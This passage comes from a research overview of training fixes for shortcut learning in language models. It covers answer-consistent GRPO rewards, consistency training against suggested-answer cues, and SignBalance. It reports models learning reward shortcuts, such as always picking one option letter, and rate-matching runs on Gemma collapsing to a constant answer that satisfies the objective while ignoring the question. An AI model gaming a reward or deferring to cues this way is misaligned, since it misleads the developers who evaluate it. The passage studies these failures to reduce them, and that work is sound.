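| Same answer after shuffling, TempCompass | 5.9% | 10.4% | 17.3% |

Ordinary GRPO made answers match the reasoning less often, and the new reward more than reversed this drop. A language model judged whether they matched. Human experts checked 50 responses per benchmark and also found more matches with the new reward than with ordinary GRPO.

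The shuffling scores are harder to interpret. The models' reasoning often ended with a phrase such as "the answer is C". If the options are then shuffled, a model that faithfully follows this phrase picks the wrong content and looks inconsistent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning that names an option's content instead of its letter, which is useful but different from removing a preference for a position.

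Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points on the video benchmarks and 1.5 points on the maths ones, while training took 24% longer. The gain was 4.8 points on MMVU but 0.3 on VideoMME. The researchers had used MMVU results to compare bonus sizes, so the MMVU gain probably overstates the method's benefit. They did not train on questions with a deliberately introduced position bias, which would directly test whether the reward prevents a model from learning to always answer A.

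### Training a model to ignore cues

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with a cue as without it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions on the same data. The cue was a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B", always placed before the question. The first version trains the model to imitate the answers it gives without the cue. The second matches its internal activations instead, and the third matches its attention patterns (how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt). The fourth, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning so that the model chooses the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it.

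All four reduced the following of wrong suggestions, but mostly when the suggestion came before the answer options. The table gives the share of this behaviour that each version removed. A negative number means that the model followed wrong suggestions more than before:

| Model and version | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
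|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, imitation | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, activations | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, attention | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, rate matching | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, imitation | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, activations | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, attention | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
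| Llama 3.1-8B, rate matching | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

When Gupta and colleagues compared only suggestions of similar strength, activation matching on Llama still removed 82% of the behaviour when the suggestion came before the options and 17% when it came after. The greater persuasiveness of suggestions after the options therefore doesn't explain the pattern. Varying the cue's position during training extended the imitation version's effect to cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the effect for cues at the start.

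Gemma's rate-matching row overstates the model's resistance to suggestions, because the model answered D on 54% of questions even without a suggestion. A model that always answers D never switches to A, B or C when somebody suggests it, so it looks perfectly resistant even though it ignores the question. The training objective doesn't penalize this, because a constant answer is the same with and without a suggestion. Several rate-matching runs on Gemma collapsed to a single letter.

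Gupta and colleagues therefore used a stricter count, treating every wrong answer as following the cue and leaving out questions whose correct answer was the model's favourite letter. By this count, rate matching on Gemma removed only 18% of the behaviour just after the options and 10% at the end. The imitation version removed 36% and 14%. Llama's rate-matching result held up much better, at 63% and 51%.

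The training also made the model less likely to follow correct suggestions. On questions that Llama got wrong unaided, it originally followed 66% of correct suggestions and 57% of wrong ones when the suggestion came before the options. After activation matching, it followed 18% and 15%. Two sets of training targets took account of whether the suggestion was right, but neither made the model selective. In most cases, they weakened the whole effect.

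How much selectivity to expect is debatable. "I believe the answer is B" contains no evidence, so on a question the model can't answer, it has little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one. Ignoring both is reasonable if the suggestions are no better than guesses. But when the user knows more than the model, a model that ignores suggestions misses correct answers, and a test that uses only wrong suggestions can't detect this.

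### Whether removing one correlation leaves others

Each of these remedies targets only a correlation or an invariance that someone has already thought of. This is a strong objection, and some of the results support it directly. Wang, Zhao and co-authors acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the inserted claim, and that no formal guarantee can cover all possible shortcuts.

After training on majority claims, their Qwen3-4B became less accurate when the correct answer was in the second of two positions, dropping from 47.7% to 40.9%. Gupta and colleagues found that imitation training made Llama more resistant to direct suggestions but more vulnerable to written arguments for a wrong option, which it followed 50.9% of the time before training and 74.3% afterwards. A similar shift from one bias to another can occur with reward models, as when a length penalty makes a policy more confident.

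Training a model to resist one cue sometimes helps it resist others. Training on majority claims also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions with distracting information from 45.9% to 85.0%, although the training never included that cue. Transfer seems most likely between cues that work in similar ways, so a team might train on several different kinds, much as tie training works best when the ties vary many features at once. This would still not cover cues unlike those used in training.

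Developers can also target an unwanted action without knowing what triggers it. Yang and colleagues' penalty for unnecessary tool calls applies whichever tag prompted the call. Answer-consistent training is also somewhat general, since it should discourage any rule that bypasses the reasoning and gives a different answer when the options are shuffled. It would not discourage a preference for the longest option, because the same option is still the longest after the shuffle.

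Wang and colleagues, who studied lucky guesses, propose SignBalance, a change to GRPO's advantage that doesn't require anyone to specify which feature to correct for. In a group with $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ wrong rollouts, it gives each correct rollout a fixed advantage $c$ and each wrong one $-c\,n^+/n^-$. Rare correct answers, which may be guesses, therefore no longer get an especially large advantage. A 500-million-parameter model trained with SignBalance averaged 36.6% accuracy over eight maths benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for ordinary GRPO. The gains were clearest on tests with few possible answers.

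But SignBalance would not prevent the always-A habit. Its advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by $c\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, which is positive in every mixed group, so it changes how much each question counts but not which rollouts it favours. The multiplier is largest in groups where most rollouts are already correct, which on the always-A questions means nearly every rollout chooses A.

For maths, the most thorough fix is to drop the answer options and have the model write the number. This removes the options' position, letter and length as cues, including any that nobody suspected. The team then needs a checker that accepts different notations, and a tag in the question could still predict when a particular method or tool will earn the reward.
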